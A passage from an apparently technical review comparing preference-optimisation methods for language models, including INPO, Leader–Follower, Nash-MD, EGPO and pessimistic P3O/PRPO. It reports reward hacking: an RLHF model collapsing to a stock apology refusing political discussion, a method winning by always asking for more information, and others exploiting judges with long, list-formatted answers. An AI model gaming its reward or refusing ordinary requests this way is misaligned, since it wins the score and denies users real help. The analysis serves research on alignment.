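|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

Replacing the reward model with the preference model added 0.2 to 5.4 points, while replacing iterative DPO with INPO added 8.2 to 14.1 points. A reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, so handling them can't explain INPO's lead with reward-model labels. The lead may come from more effective training, or from a difference in how far each algorithm moves from the reference policy.

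The smaller gain from the preference model is consistent with the case against Bradley–Terry, but this preference model may simply have been more accurate than this reward model, as Ye and colleagues found on reasoning pairs. The study doesn't isolate the effect of data composition either. Each algorithm generates its own pairs from the second round onwards, so the compared responses change along with other factors.

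### When the judge also supplies the training signal

Pásztor and colleagues list lower data sensitivity among the advantages of their Leader–Follower method. They support this with a worked example in which omitting one pair of a three-response cycle from the data changes RLHF's winner. Their experiments test only final quality, not data sensitivity. The main test used prompts from HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer. Each of the dataset's five rated qualities has its own reward model, and the probability that one response is preferred to another is the share of the five models that score it at least as high. For verbosity and complexity, lower ratings count as better.

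By this measure, RLHF lost to Nash-MD in 60.7% of comparisons, to the Leader in 61.3% and to the Follower in 65.6%. The Leader and Nash-MD tied. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time, but it needs two generations per answer because it revises the Leader's draft. The results depend on model size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nash-MD beat the Leader 62.3% of the time and roughly tied with the Follower.

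RLHF's poor results are weak evidence against it. Pásztor and colleagues found that the RLHF model had collapsed to a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics. The judge still preferred this model to the starting model 59% of the time. The apology was short and simple, so it won 85% of comparisons on verbosity and 89% on complexity, but only 32% on helpfulness. The RLHF run maximised the average of the five models' raw scores, in which verbosity and complexity had the highest values, whereas Nash-MD was trained on the models' votes. The experiment did not include fitting a single reward model to pooled comparisons, the step that makes RLHF sensitive to sampling.

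The game-theoretic methods could exploit the same judge. One setting of the Leader–Follower method reached an 85% win rate over the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model by answering every prompt with a short request for more information. An independent judge of helpfulness would presumably have scored these replies much lower.

Even so, these five reward models would suit a decisive test. Their preferences are known exactly, stay fixed, and often violate Bradley–Terry. For 57% of prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained a cycle. A panel of only five voters can easily produce cycles when it ranks so many responses, so this figure doesn't show that cycles are common among people.

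The larger run used a separate judge and started from Tülu 3's supervised model, which scored 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for length. After training, the Leader scored 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%. Tülu 3's own DPO model, trained from the same starting point on other models' responses, scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, DPO scored highest at 40.2%, followed by the Follower at 34.5% and the Leader at 25.6%. The Follower was worse than the Leader at following checkable instructions, scoring 61.9% on the IFEval benchmark against the Leader's 71.7%. Training doesn't seem to be the cause, because the supervised model already scored lower when it revised a draft (59.9%) than when it answered directly (67.5%). This run didn't include an NLHF model, so it can't separate the effect of the sequential game from that of the labels.

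Zhou and colleagues also tested EGPO on language models and report that it achieved higher pairwise win rates than baseline methods trained for the same number of epochs. They measured win rates with the preference function that defines the game, which they call the ground truth preference. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms that seek the same equilibrium, but it doesn't show how well that equilibrium matches what people want, or whether it would change if annotators had compared different responses.

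### Pessimism and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a policy's learned score while the quality of its responses stagnates or falls. Gupta and colleagues try to prevent it with P3O, which trains the policy and an adversary together. P3O trains the policy to beat a moving average of its past versions, and the adversary to adjust the preference model so that the policy loses. The adversary is penalised for departing from the preferences fitted to the data. The policy therefore gains little from responses whose quality is uncertain given the data. A variant called PRPO uses a reward model instead of a preference model.

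They compared P3O and PRPO with DPO, Nash-EMA (a version of NLHF without pessimism) and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. On both summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates over the starting model than DPO and REINFORCE, and DPO became worse with prolonged training. P3O also did better than PRPO, which is fairly clean evidence for preference models because the two algorithms are otherwise the same.

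REINFORCE and Nash-EMA exploited flaws in the learned preferences by producing long responses and lists. On helpfulness, their responses were 40 to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, and Nash-EMA did so more than half the time. NLHF's equilibrium therefore does not protect against flaws in the learned preferences.

On summarisation, the KL penalty did not stop REINFORCE's summaries from becoming much longer. REINFORCE stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, yet those two methods kept to the length of the preferred summaries in the data. A small divergence can therefore still consist mostly of a change in length.

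These runs don't test the restriction on the opponent that Gupta and colleagues proposed for responses missing from the data. Its strength was set to zero because the starting model was similar to the source of the training responses. The language-model results therefore support pessimism about the learned preferences, while the evidence for restricting the opponent comes from the three-answer game.

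Nash-EMA matched the pessimistic methods on helpfulness when Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge, and it won the head-to-head comparisons. Gemini was not used in training, but like the preference model, it favoured long answers. When it was instructed to look for concise as well as helpful responses, P3O and PRPO won by a wide margin. A separate judge is therefore only a partial safeguard, since it can have the same bias as the training signal.
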